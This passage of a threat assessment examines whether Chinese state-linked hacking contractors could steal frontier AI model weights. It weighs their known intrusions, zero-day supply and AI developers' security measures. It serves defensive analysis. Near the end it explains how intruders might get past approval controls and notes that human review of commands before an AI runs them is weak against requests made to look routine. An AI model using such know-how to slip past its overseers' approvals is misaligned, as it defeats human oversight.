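| May 2018 | US Department of Energy | Scanning for flaws | Failed |
| August 2019 | US Justice Department, Federal Reserve and NASA | Known flaw in Pulse Secure VPN | Failed at NASA; not stated for the others |
| March 2020 | US Department of Health and Human Services | Scanning | Failed |
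| 2021 | Taiwanese energy sector | Not stated | Remote-access malware installed |
| July to August 2021 | A US state government and a large retailer | Known flaw in F5 equipment | Not stated |
| February 2024 | A US semiconductor company | Scanning of Ivanti devices | Failed |
| May 2024 | More than 300 organisations worldwide | Check Point flaw, at least in part | Data stolen |
| September 2024 | Three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another federal health agency and a US maker of security devices | Ivanti zero-days | Breached |
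| April 2025 | A US biotechnology company | Known flaw in CrushFTP | Flaw exploited; extent not stated |
| February 2026 | A US state government | Known flaw in BeyondTrust | Not stated |
| March 2026 | US Senate and a hospital system | Scanning | Failed |
| June 2026 | A US election system | Scanning | Failed |

Early news coverage overstated this record. The Justice Department (2026) at first listed the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among QTFY's victims. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets", explaining that its affidavit had described only some of them as compromised (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*). NASA had patched the targeted software, and the attack on it failed. The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* notes that being a target of state hackers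 is close to routine for a federal agency.

The failures are also less reassuring than they look. In every case that the agencies mark as unsuccessful, QTFY had been scanning for a flaw, which takes very little effort per target and doesn't really test what the group can do. The Energy Department kept QTFY out in 2018, as did the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2020, but in September 2024 QTFY used the Ivanti zero-days to get into three Energy Department laboratories and two HHS agencies. Those were probably separate networks with different defences, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with good patching holding off such a group until it gets a zero-day.

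The theft from more than 300 organisations is the largest success in the table, but it may not have reached their internal servers. The Check Point flaw let an outsider read files on the gateway. Those files can include scrambled passwords, which are valuable, but copying them requires far less access than copying documents from an internal server. The agencies say that QTFY took data from all these organisations, but they don't say what kind or how much.

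The intrusion at the maker of security devices is perhaps more relevant to an AI developer, because such a company should know how to protect itself, though some security companies are not good at this. The company's name and the extent of the breach are not public.

None of the entries includes a dwell time. Kapko's figure of more than eight years unnoticed is better read as the age of the operation than as the length of a single intrusion. Even "unnoticed" is doubtful, since The Record reports that investigators had been looking into QTFY's infrastructure since 2018. The NSA (2026) does report that QTFY took legitimate usernames and passwords from compromised systems to keep its access, so a later patch would not necessarily have locked it out.

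QTFY was careless in other ways. It used a Gmail account with its own name in the address, which received complaints from victims in 2019 and 2020, and it left parts of one botnet platform in web directories that anyone could open. It also hard-coded domain names into QScan and QTRouter, so both stopped working when the US government seized those domains in August 2026. An intelligence service planning a theft that had to stay secret for a year would probably want a contractor to be more careful, or would keep QTFY away from the most sensitive part of the job.

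QTFY has at least shown an interest in organizations similar to AI developers. "They just love hitting research communities," Lumen told The Hacker News, attributing this to the collaborative nature of advanced science. A university that shares data with partners around the world is hard to secure. AI developers' laboratories are more secretive, though their researchers also work with outsiders.

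### Salt Typhoon and the telecom networks

The intruders known as Salt Typhoon broke into telecom companies around the world. The 13-country advisory of August 2025 dates their activity back to at least 2021 and records no use of zero-days by them. They had much success exploiting known vulnerabilities in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and one of the Cisco flaws dated from 2018. Several of these vulnerabilities had been zero-days when somebody first exploited them.

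They then kept their access to the routers by changing the settings. They added their own addresses to the lists of those allowed to connect, opened extra ways to log in and set up tunnels to carry data out. They also recorded network traffic to collect administrators' passwords, and moved from one network to the next over trusted connections. All of this uses features that engineers need for ordinary work, so there was little malware to find. Cisco reported that the intruders had stayed in one victim's equipment for more than three years.

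The intruders had to understand how large carriers run their networks, down to the habits of the engineers, and avoid breaking anything, which is a different skill from finding a zero-day. The FBI said in August 2025 that they had hit at least 200 American organisations and had been active in 80 countries, which suggests that they could do this repeatedly.

The three companies named in the advisory are Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. The agencies say only that these firms supplied cyber-related products and services, which could mean anything from software to teams of hackers. In January 2025, the US Treasury accused Sichuan Juxinhe of direct involvement in breaking into American telecom companies. There is no comparable public claim about the other two.

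The attribution to China is therefore much stronger than the attribution of any particular skill to any particular firm. Every agency that signed the advisory endorses the attribution to China, but there is almost no public evidence on whether Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie could keep access to a carrier's router for three years. The FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force have since added that an MSS unit that did business with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie also did business with QTFY's employer, and that another of that employer's MSS customers had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Firms of very different ability evidently sell to some of the same offices, which could in principle combine what they buy.

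### What access to a telecom network is good for

American officials said in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen large numbers of call records from US carriers, obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. Beijing could have used the wiretap data to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

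An AI developer's staff use the same phone networks. Call records could help a spy work out who runs a company's computing clusters and whom that person trusts, which would help the spy write a convincing message or choose someone to recruit. An intruder in the right part of the network might also read login codes sent by text message. Hardware security keys remove that risk because they don't depend on the phone network.

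Carriers also connect directly to one another and to their business customers, and may trust traffic from these partners more than traffic from the open internet. The American carrier T-Mobile said in November 2024 that intruders had tried to reach it through another provider's connected network. It said it had cut the connection and kept the intruders away from customers' calls and messages. The company had an interest in saying so, but if its account is right, a defender that does not trust connected networks can stop an intruder who is already inside one.

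An intruder who controls a carrier's routers does not thereby gain access to a system whose owner encrypts its traffic and secures its servers separately. The intruder can see which machines are exchanging data, when, and how much, but can't read the contents. Redirecting the connection to a fake server should also fail, because properly configured software checks the other side's identity before sending anything. If a developer keeps its model weights on servers that accept only encrypted connections from a few approved machines, the intruder still has to take over one of those machines or steal its credentials.

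Salt Typhoon's intrusions suggest that China can intercept communications in other countries as well as its own, with help from private companies. Such interception is one of the state resources in an OC4 operation. It would give the attackers more information for an operation against an AI developer, but they would still have to get from an employee's account to the weights, which is the hardest part.

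### How far to trust the accusations

Beijing rejects these allegations. After the March 2025 charges, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called them a "smear" and asked for "sufficient evidence rather than groundless speculation", the Associated Press reported. After the QTFY seizures, the embassy told Reuters that the United States was using national security as a pretext for restrictions on Chinese companies, according to Vicens and Satter.

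These statements don't address the technical evidence, so they give little reason to doubt it. The complaint about motive has some merit, though. US officials do use such cases to justify sanctions, and the Justice Department's mistake over QTFY made the threat look larger than its own affidavit supported.

An indictment is weaker evidence than its detail suggests. A grand jury hears only the prosecution's side and needs only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors leave out whatever would expose an informant or a surveillance method, so outsiders often can't check how investigators linked a server to a named person. If the defendant stays in China, prosecutors never have to prove that link in court.

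Some of the evidence doesn't depend on American prosecutors. Sophos and Lumen did their own research, twelve other countries signed the Salt Typhoon advisory, and i-Soon's files were leaked. It would be very surprising if the contractor market did not exist or if its firms did not break into foreign networks. Claims about particular people, and about how much a firm did on its own, deserve more doubt.

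Prosecutors are also more likely to identify hackers who make mistakes. A contractor that never used a Gmail account in its own name would be less likely to appear in an affidavit, so the public record may understate what the best firms can do, by an unknown amount.

### Which skills are proven

Chinese contractors can clearly exploit edge devices on a large scale within weeks of a flaw becoming public. They can also build relay networks that last for years. There is good though untested evidence that at least one, Sichuan Silence, has found a serious zero-day itself, and that others have used zero-days whose source is unknown. It is well established that Salt Typhoon and the Treasury intruders stayed inside networks for months, but in both cases it is uncertain how much of the work contractors did.

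Most of this is well beyond what i-Soon could do, and it puts the better firms at OC3 when they concentrate on one victim, which they seldom seem to do. The Justice Department said that private hackers in many other cases, like i-Soon, "targeted victims speculatively", according to GPS Daily's *Chinese hackers indicted in US for Treasury breach, other attacks*. A contractor that scans two million times in a day and breaks into whatever it can will collect many victims, but we can infer almost nothing from that about its odds against a single company chosen in advance. If one organisation in a thousand is exposed to a new flaw, a scan of 300,000 will find 300 victims, and the chance that a particular AI developer is among them could still be close to zero.

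No public case shows a contractor using a breached edge device to get into a separately guarded system whose owner was looking for intruders, or moving terabytes out of such a system unnoticed. Terabytes are far more data than mailboxes or password files contain.

The missing evidence should not count for too much, because victims and governments rarely publish what happened after a break-in. For example, published accounts don't establish how far QTFY got at the three Energy Department laboratories. If it got no further than the Ivanti appliances, the intrusions add little to what was already known, which is that QTFY scans quickly and is well equipped. But at least one contractor has already done a good part of what stealing model weights would require if QTFY reached the laboratories' restricted research systems.

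## Would the state give such a job to a contractor, and equip it?

A contractor doesn't need to find its own zero-days if a state customer can supply them. *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) describes a system in which a small number of elite researchers, mostly at large technology companies, find flaws in Western products. Government agencies then collect the flaws and pass them to contracted hackers, who stay out of public view. If this is right, a firm like i-Soon could be much more dangerous on a particular job than the skills of its own staff would suggest. There is good evidence that the government collects the flaws, but much less that it passes them to contractors.

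### The Tianfu Cup

Chinese teams used to dominate Pwn2Own, a contest in Vancouver where researchers win money by breaking into fully updated products. Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) reports that they took 79% of the prize money in 2017. Beijing barred them from foreign contests in 2018, and that November a domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu. It paid out $1.9 million in 2021. Bernsen reports 30 successful attacks on American software there that year, 40% more than at Pwn2Own.

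Benincasa collected several cases in which a flaw may have passed from Chinese researchers to hackers working for the state.

| Date | Flaw | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A critical flaw found by Qihoo 360, a large Chinese antivirus company | APT40, a group that hacks for the MSS, used it a month before its public disclosure | Qihoo 360 or the MSS gave it to APT40 |
| November 2018 | "Chaos", an iPhone exploit that won $200,000 at the Tianfu Cup | Hackers used it against Uyghurs from shortly after the contest until Apple's patch in January 2019 | The government got it through the contest |
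| October 2021 | A Microsoft Exchange flaw shown at the contest | Attackers were using it three days later | They had early access |
| October 2021 | VMware flaws shown at the contest | VMware took nearly four months to release patches. It said the researchers had told the Chinese government about the flaws, then retracted this | The government could have used them in the meantime |
| After the 2021 contest | The contest's exploits in general | i-Soon's founders discussed in a chat how the police ministry gives them to Jiangsu province | Some reach contractors |

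In most of these cases, the evidence is timing. Three days is very little time to find and exploit an Exchange flaw after hearing only that someone else has done it. Two teams sometimes find the same flaw independently, and an attacker may already have been using a flaw when a researcher showed it on stage, but several such coincidences in four years are hard to explain by chance. At least some contest exploits therefore probably reached state hackers.

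Only one of the cases involves a hacking group known to work under contract, and that group, APT40, is tied to Hainan Xiandun, the MSS front company. Bernsen notes that a 2021 US indictment accused provincial MSS officers of supplying Hainan Xiandun with malware for use against foreign governments. This is the best evidence of the MSS equipping a nominally private firm, but it doesn't show whether the ministry would trust an independent business with such tools.

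### What i-Soon's founders said about police exploits

The chats between i-Soon's founders are a rare account of where software flaws go once the government has them. As Bernsen reads them, the police ministry sends Tianfu Cup exploits every year to Jiangsu and other "strong provinces". The founders asked their contacts where the latest batch had gone and learned that the police in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, had it.

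The ministry often passes on unfinished exploits. A contestant may submit proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw exists but may do no more than crash the target. Turning that code into a reliable way into the target can take a lot of work, and against modern software it may require using several flaws in sequence. The founders said that city and prefecture police could give such "semi-finished" flaws to companies to complete. i-Soon's chief executive compared the process to a group writing assignment.

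They also described a different arrangement, in which a provincial office asks its local branches for a list of targets, breaks in, and gives the access to the branch that wanted it. The local branch and any contractor it employs then never need to see the exploit. An agency worried about losing a valuable zero-day would presumably prefer this.

All of this is second-hand, because the founders were repeating what their contacts had told them. *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024) presents it only as what i-Soon's staff believed. Bernsen doesn't report that i-Soon ever received a contest exploit. The company may not have been able to do much with one, since it had only a handful of capable intruders and its founders also talked about how hard it is to exploit flaws in Apple's iOS. Unfinished exploits help a firm with good researchers much more than a weak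 one.

It is also unclear which ministry the founders meant. Benincasa thinks that "public security" in the chats probably refers to the MSS, whose officers often pose as police and whose Jiangsu branch has worked out of police buildings. That branch is known for stealing intellectual property, which would make it a much more plausible customer for model weights than a city police force. However, i-Soon sold to both ministries and had good reason to distinguish them, so the literal reading, the Ministry of Public Security, seems at least as likely. *The Chinese Ministry of Public Security as an External Influence Agency* (Goto and Seto, 2025) describes how that ministry's covert work has expanded beyond China's borders.

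### The 48-hour rule

In September 2021 China began requiring organisations that do business there to report zero-days to the authorities within 48 hours. That November an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4j flaw and told the software's maintainers directly. According to Benincasa, the government then fined Alibaba for failing to report the flaw to the authorities, and the industry ministry suspended its information-sharing work with the company.

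Companies also report flaws directly to the MSS through an older channel, a national vulnerability database that the ministry operates. They join voluntarily, and the database sorts them into three tiers by how many flaws they submit each year. Only 29 were in the top tier in 2024. They included Qihoo 360, Tencent, Ant Group and Cyber Kunlun, which employ many of the researchers who report the most flaws to Apple, Google and Microsoft. Recorded Future found in 2017 that the MSS assesses submissions for their usefulness in intelligence operations.

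The legal duty and the penalty are documented, but there is no public record of how many reported flaws the MSS exploits or how many of those it gives to contractors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government and that it often employs contractors, but these could be separate practices. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China probably has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. It also finds that observed Chinese use of zero-days has fallen since 2023, which is consistent with stockpiling, a shortage, or hackers getting better at avoiding notice.

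The reporting rule gives the state a head start, but usually a temporary one, because the vendor tends to learn of the flaw too. The advantage lasts until customers install a patch. VMware's customers waited nearly four months for one, though the wait will be shorter for many other flaws. If an operation lasts a year and each flaw is useful for three months, the intruders need four flaws in succession, or they have to use the first to steal passwords and rely on those afterwards. A state with a large reserve could supply four, but it would probably hesitate to give them all to a firm that might use them on jobs for other customers.

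Outsiders can see less of this system than they could a few years ago. Experts told Insurance Journal (2025) that Chinese hacking research had become more secretive since the reporting laws, and that they often learned of new techniques only when someone used them in a real attack. The 2023 Tianfu Cup had many more Chinese products among its targets. The contest was not held in 2024 or 2025, then returned in January 2026. The police ministry now runs it, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*.

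The organisers published no results in 2026. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* puts the prize fund at about $140,000, less than half of what one team won for a single iPhone exploit in 2021. Such small prizes may mean that the best exploits now go to the government by another route. The same article lists targets including Palo Alto security equipment and popular tools for sharing and running AI models, such as Hugging Face and Ollama. An exploit for one of those AI tools might help an intruder reach a researcher's computer, but frontier AI developers are unlikely to keep their best models on such tools.

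### Tools that several groups share

Contractors can also become more capable by buying malware. The best-known example is ShadowPad, a program that gives an intruder lasting control of a computer and accepts add-on modules for particular tasks. Recorded Future has tracked more than thirteen Chinese groups using it, and screenshots in i-Soon's files indicate that i-Soon was selling access to it. i-Soon also offered customers a Linux version of Winnti, another shared program. Its control panel has the same internal name as one that US prosecutors had tied to Chengdu 404. i-Soon was probably reselling this version, since it seems to have bought its Linux malware from a partner.

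Recorded Future calls the suppliers behind such programs "digital quartermasters". It is well established that the groups use the same programs, but it is an inference that they get them from a few commercial suppliers. The i-Soon files made that inference much stronger. QTFY, which built scanning and relay platforms for government customers, also fits the description of a digital quartermaster.

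Sharing gives a small company with a few competent intruders malware that took years to develop, so it can do jobs that would otherwise be well beyond it. But each extra user makes it more likely that a security company will obtain a copy and learn to recognise it. i-Soon may have helped make ShadowPad harder to recognise. Recorded Future thinks the firm was probably an original developer of ScatterBee, a program that disguises ShadowPad, which is one of the few signs of technical originality in its record. Even so, a hardened target will be looking for ShadowPad, which thirteen groups have used over a decade. For a secret operation against such a target, the state would want malware that nobody had used before, and would have to keep it off the resale market.

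### Do contractors have the right incentives?

Most of the public contracts are for small jobs with a clear result. In the documents Bernsen examined, a PLA branch in Hubei and the police in Haikou require i-Soon to regularly deliver the contents of particular mailboxes. An official can easily check whether the emails have arrived, but would find it much harder to tell whether a team that has spent eight months inside an AI developer's network without delivering anything is making progress or wasting money.

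A firm paid by results would also have to finance the work until it succeeded. At an illustrative $40,000 a year each, ten skilled hackers would cost $800,000 over two years, about three and a half times what i-Soon's average customer bureau would have paid it in a year. i-Soon could hardly have afforded this, since Bernsen found that it had relied on investment from Qi Anxin to pay its departments, and a company in that position will take work that pays sooner.

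A hacker who breaks into an AI company without knowing whether anyone will pay for the weights may take what sells easily, such as emails or customer records, and expose the intrusion by doing so. Several contractors working on speculation might also break into the same company without knowing about one another. Each would raise the chance that the defenders notice something and start a search that finds all of them.

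All of these problems could be overcome. A ministry could pay a monthly fee instead of a price per mailbox, forbid the contractor from taking other work, and put its own officer in charge. The contractor would then be more like a department of the ministry, and the customer would have to be a national office or a rich provincial one. The MSS could go further and set up a new front company for the purpose, as it apparently did in Hainan. This would give it most of the control it has over its own staff.

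A contractor that speculatively tries to hack thousands of organisations might find a working login for an AI developer or one of its suppliers. It couldn't do much with this itself, but it could sell the login to an MSS office with a better team. The state could then benefit without having assigned the job, as long as the contractor knew whom to contact. Criminals already sell access in this way. CrowdStrike (2026) counted 277 technology companies to which brokers advertised access in the year to March 2026, nearly 30% more than before.

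### Reasons to use them anyway, and reasons not to

Deniability, the usual argument for using contractors, may be worth less for stealing model weights than for ordinary espionage. Few organisations have both the computers to run a frontier model and a reason to risk stealing one, so American officials would suspect Beijing whoever carried out the theft. They already attribute contractors' intrusions to the Chinese state and name the firms. Using contractors would still let Beijing deny ordering the theft, which might matter in a diplomatic dispute.

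The need for labour is a better argument for using contractors. RAND's OC4 operation has a hundred people from several professions, and much of their work is tedious, such as finding out who works on which system, running relay networks and translating stolen messages. A ministry that used its own experts for all this would have fewer of them for other targets. Contractors could do many of these jobs without knowing what they were for. In the Powerock case, an MSS officer allegedly told Xu Zewei which researchers' mailboxes to get. An officer who wanted the mailboxes of an AI company's engineers wouldn't have to explain why.

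The market also has specialists, such as NoSugarTech, which supplied i-Soon. The prime contractors that Bernsen describes are used to combining several smaller firms' work into one product. A large contractor could in principle assemble a team, much as an arms manufacturer does, for a job too difficult for any single small firm.

The leaks are the strongest reason to keep the best work in-house, since contractors could expose a secret that has to last for years. i-Soon's leaked files revealed its customers, prices and methods, and helped researchers connect three hacking groups to the company. People also move between firms and take what they know with them. Bernsen found that i-Soon and its partners hired each other's staff, that a Chengdu 404 researcher had applied for a job at i-Soon, and that the founders seem to have been drinking companions of men the FBI had charged.

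Government agencies leak as well. Edward Snowden, who exposed many of the NSA's programmes in 2013, worked for a contractor, but he had a security clearance and worked on the agency's own systems. Clearances and secure buildings don't prevent all leaks, but they probably prevent many of the kind that i-Soon suffered. A ministry could require them for contractors too, and i-Soon already sent experts to work at customers' premises.

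### How the MSS divides the work

Kozy (2022), a former FBI cyber expert, testified to a US commission that the MSS had several advantages over the PLA's hacking units. He said that its 13th Bureau was closely involved in Chinese vulnerability research and so provided "better exploits and tooling", and that its provincial offices were skilled at recruiting leading figures from underground hacking groups. He also thought that the ministry suffered less from corruption and moonlighting because of an earlier disciplinary campaign. His testimony suggests that a central bureau supplies the tools and provincial offices find the people, some of whom are contractors.

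There may be no clear line between jobs for the MSS and jobs for contractors, and the known cases broadly fit this view. Officers of the Shanghai bureau allegedly chose targets for Powerock, and provincial officers in Hainan allegedly supplied malware to their front company. Government personnel also used QTFY's relay network, which a contractor had built. *A three-beat waltz*, a study of the Chinese system, concludes that the hacking groups known to Western researchers are probably mixtures of private and state hackers working together, rather than single units.

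Public cases can't show what the ministry won't give contractors. An operation that MSS staff carried out alone, with tools from the 13th Bureau, would be less likely to end in a leak or an indictment, so some of the best Chinese operations may be missing from the public record. The number of contractors in indictments therefore doesn't prove that they do most of the difficult work.

There is little good evidence of how the division of work has changed since 2024. After the i-Soon leak, Recorded Future suggested that the security services might keep using the firm for certain targets or give it only less important work. If they demoted it, they were already sorting jobs by how much they trusted the supplier. However, RUSI's commentary on the early Chinese hackers says that private proxies are carrying out a growing share of operations, and the MSS and PLA were still customers of QTFY when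 the US government seized its platforms in August 2026. The PLA has also reorganised its cyber forces, creating a separate Cyberspace Force. Recorded Future expects this to make operations more effective, but the military may still need as many contractors.

The state would probably not give a contractor the whole job of stealing a frontier model. It would more likely run the operation itself, or through a front, and buy scanning, relays, stolen mailboxes and perhaps an exploit from contractors. Contractors could contribute a good deal this way while the MSS kept its best tools and the final stage of the theft to itself.

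### Does China need stolen weights?

Chinese companies have found another way to get some of what a theft would provide. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

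The companies could run these campaigns without breaking into any systems. They sent their questions through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and through a grey market of "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, software switched automatically to another. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and makes it cheaper.

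The agencies say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. That is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them, and it doesn't involve the hacking contractors. Some of the details also look doubtful. The models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after both, though later versions of R1 and V3 might explain this. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports that China had already rejected similar accusations that the White House made in April.

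A weaker model can learn a strong model's reasoning steps by training on answers that include them, which is why the companies tried to extract those steps. Distillation still requires a decent model to start from and computers to train it. It copies only what the questions bring out, and only from models that the developer lets customers use. The developer can also try to make the copy worse by subtly altering its answers to suspected distillers, as the agencies recommend American companies do.

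Someone who steals the weights has the complete model, possibly an unreleased one, including abilities that no distiller thought to ask about. They can train it further, remove its refusals, study its internal workings, and generate as much training data as their computers allow. They can also see the probability the model gives each possible next token. A smaller model learns more from these probabilities than from the finished answer, and a distiller usually sees few or none of them.

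These differences matter more to an intelligence service or a military than to a company that wants a good coding assistant to sell. The company can get much of the way by distillation, and if it sold a stolen model openly, the original developer might recognise it. An intelligence service or a military might want an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills, to run in secret on its own computers. It might also want to look for weaknesses in a model that the American government uses. Distillation is a poor substitute for stealing the model in either case.

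Stolen weights would lose value quickly as better models came out. If hackers take two years to reach a developer's servers, they need to steal whatever model is there by then, not the one that prompted the order. The weights also don't include the training data or the methods for making the next model. A Chinese official deciding where to assign a limited number of first-rate hackers might reasonably have them steal research ideas instead, or choose a different target.

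Distillation therefore probably reduces the demand for stolen weights today, but that could change. The agencies say Chinese companies use distillation to try to close a performance gap with American models. If American developers get better at blocking it, or keep more of their best models private, theft will become more attractive by comparison.

### What CrowdStrike's figures show

CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to China-linked hackers, but that count doesn't by itself show that they are already stealing AI capabilities. In its press release, CrowdStrike says the hackers want to steal AI capabilities that China can't build fast enough. In its summary of the report, it says only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target", which it infers from China's industrial goals. SOFX goes further than the summary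 by describing AI assets as the primary objective.

The report's technology sector is also very broad. It covers hardware, IT services, semiconductors and software, according to TechInformed, so a mail provider in Southeast Asia counts as much as a frontier AI developer. Most of CrowdStrike's examples are unrelated to AI. One group targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government communications. Another tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations, mainly American. A third, which CrowdStrike calls Warp Panda, repeatedly exploited flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access. This comes closest to what stealing model weights would require, but CrowdStrike doesn't say that Warp Panda looked for weights. It also says that Chinese groups broke into technology companies to reach those companies' customers.

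The 58% is a share of the attacks that CrowdStrike saw and could attribute to a government. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and what it sees depends on who its customers are. China's share also depends on which operations are counted. A single North Korean group, whose members get hired at technology companies under false identities, accounted for 47% of state-sponsored operations in which a person was working by hand inside the network. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so they must come from different counts, and China's share of the second can't have been above 53%.

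None of the incidents in CrowdStrike's summary is an attempt to steal model weights. This is weak evidence that there were no such attempts, because CrowdStrike may not monitor the leading AI developers' networks, and wouldn't necessarily publish what it found there. The 58% figure shows that Chinese groups often break into technology companies, but break-ins at the better-defended companies would be a better guide to the danger to AI developers than the overall percentage.

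## How well defended are frontier AI developers?

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's latest disclosures on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic thinks no frontier AI developer, including itself, can currently stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new zero-day attacks. A "hardened" developer may therefore be protected against criminals and rival companies, but not against China's Ministry of State Security (MSS).

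Anthropic is the easiest developer to assess because it has published a lot about its own weaknesses, much of it voluntarily. Its faults are therefore better known than its competitors', but it doesn't necessarily have more of them.

### Which attackers does Anthropic plan for?

Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of measures it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is different from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced the measures alongside the model Claude Opus 4. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained which attackers it was and wasn't trying to stop. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement, since Anthropic sorts attackers differently from RAND.

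| Attacker | Does ASL-3 aim to stop them? | Nearest RAND capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes, most of them | OC2 to OC3 |
| Employees with no route to the systems that process weights | Yes | OC3 |
| Employees who have access to those systems or can request it | No | OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop new zero-day attacks | No | OC3 to OC4 |
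| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 to OC5 |

Anthropic calls the employees in the third row "sophisticated insiders", but defines them by their access rather than their skill. A researcher who has never hacked anything would count if they could request temporary access to a server that runs the model. A foreign intelligence service would want to recruit these insiders most.

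Anthropic narrowed its promise to defend against insiders in the same month that it activated ASL-3. Until 14 May 2025, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called the revision minor. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3, if it works as intended, is roughly equivalent to SL3 against outsiders but weaker against staff.

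Whether a Chinese contractor is in scope depends on who is behind it. i-Soon working alone would be in scope, since it had no exploits of its own and little state support on most jobs. QTFY's mass scanning would probably be in scope too, because Anthropic excludes state programmes only if they target it specifically. A contractor would be out of scope if the MSS had given it a zero-day and told it to get Claude's weights. Anthropic doesn't name the ten or so non-state groups, so we don't know if any Chinese contractor is among them.

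The real defences could be stronger than their stated scope suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less than they expect to deliver. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking secure, so its admission that it can't stop states is more credible than a boast would be.

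Critics think this standard is too low for what Anthropic now has to protect. The August report revealed "Model 2", an internal model that is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) argues that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still treats states as out of scope. Attackers couldn't distill Model 2 instead of stealing it, because outsiders can't use it.

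### The other developers

It is harder to say which attackers the other leading developers can stop, partly because each describes its security aims in its own terms. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework did use RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These recommendations applied to models that reach a given level of ability and did not describe how well the company's servers were protected at the time. They referred to RAND's general principles instead of its lists of measures.

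xAI, now part of SpaceX, said in its August 2025 framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information. Taken at face value, that is close to SL3 for outsiders and makes no claim about states. Meta's framework of February 2025 promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which doesn't correspond to any RAND level. OpenAI's, from April 2025, set its own "High" standard of security controls without tying it to RAND's scale. Any of these may have changed since.

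The best overall estimate is informal. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on some of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works with these companies' security staff, so she was well placed to know. However, she also has a professional interest in persuading people that the problem is urgent, and she said that none of this was public.

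That estimate is a year and a half old. Developers have had time to improve, but Anthropic's statement in August 2026 suggests that none had reached SL4, since SL4 is supposed to stop most standard operations by leading states. Having some SL4 measures doesn't amount to SL4 security, because an attacker can choose the weakest way in.

### What each measure blocks

Anthropic lists ten of its main security controls, and several would defeat methods that Chinese contractors are known to use. i-Soon mostly got in by phishing, which is much harder against staff who log in with hardware security keys, as Anthropic's do. A stolen password is little use on a hacker's own laptop, because only company-managed devices that Anthropic has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from outside approved network locations, and privileged logins to Anthropic's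 cloud systems expire after an hour. Hackers who collect administrators' passwords, as Salt Typhoon did, would still have to take over an approved machine and work from there.

Taking over that machine is harder if it runs only software that Anthropic has approved. This can block malware such as ShadowPad no matter how it arrives. It helps less when attackers exploit a flaw in an approved program or come in through a trusted supplier's tool. The intruders at the US Treasury came in through remote-support software that the department used, so a list of approved software would presumably have let it run.

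If the model weights are on a separate network, an intruder who has broken into a firewall or an employee's laptop can't go straight to them. The intruder has to find a permitted connection between the networks and get through it, and each attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice. In 2024 Anthropic also planned to set traps, including fake model weights that no honest employee would have a reason to open.

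RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights, since each copy is another place to steal them from. This is hard for a company that sells access to its models around the world, because it needs a copy wherever it runs them. Anthropic offers Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the problem to get worse as it adds computing providers, some with weaker security than others. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, and that she expected developers to phase this out.

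Requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights means that one stolen account or one bribed employee isn't enough to steal them. But people who approve routine requests all day may stop reading them. Anthropic has seen this with a different kind of approval, where employees review commands before Claude runs them on their computers. It found the reviews weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless. An intruder with one employee's account might get the second approval by making a request that looks routine.

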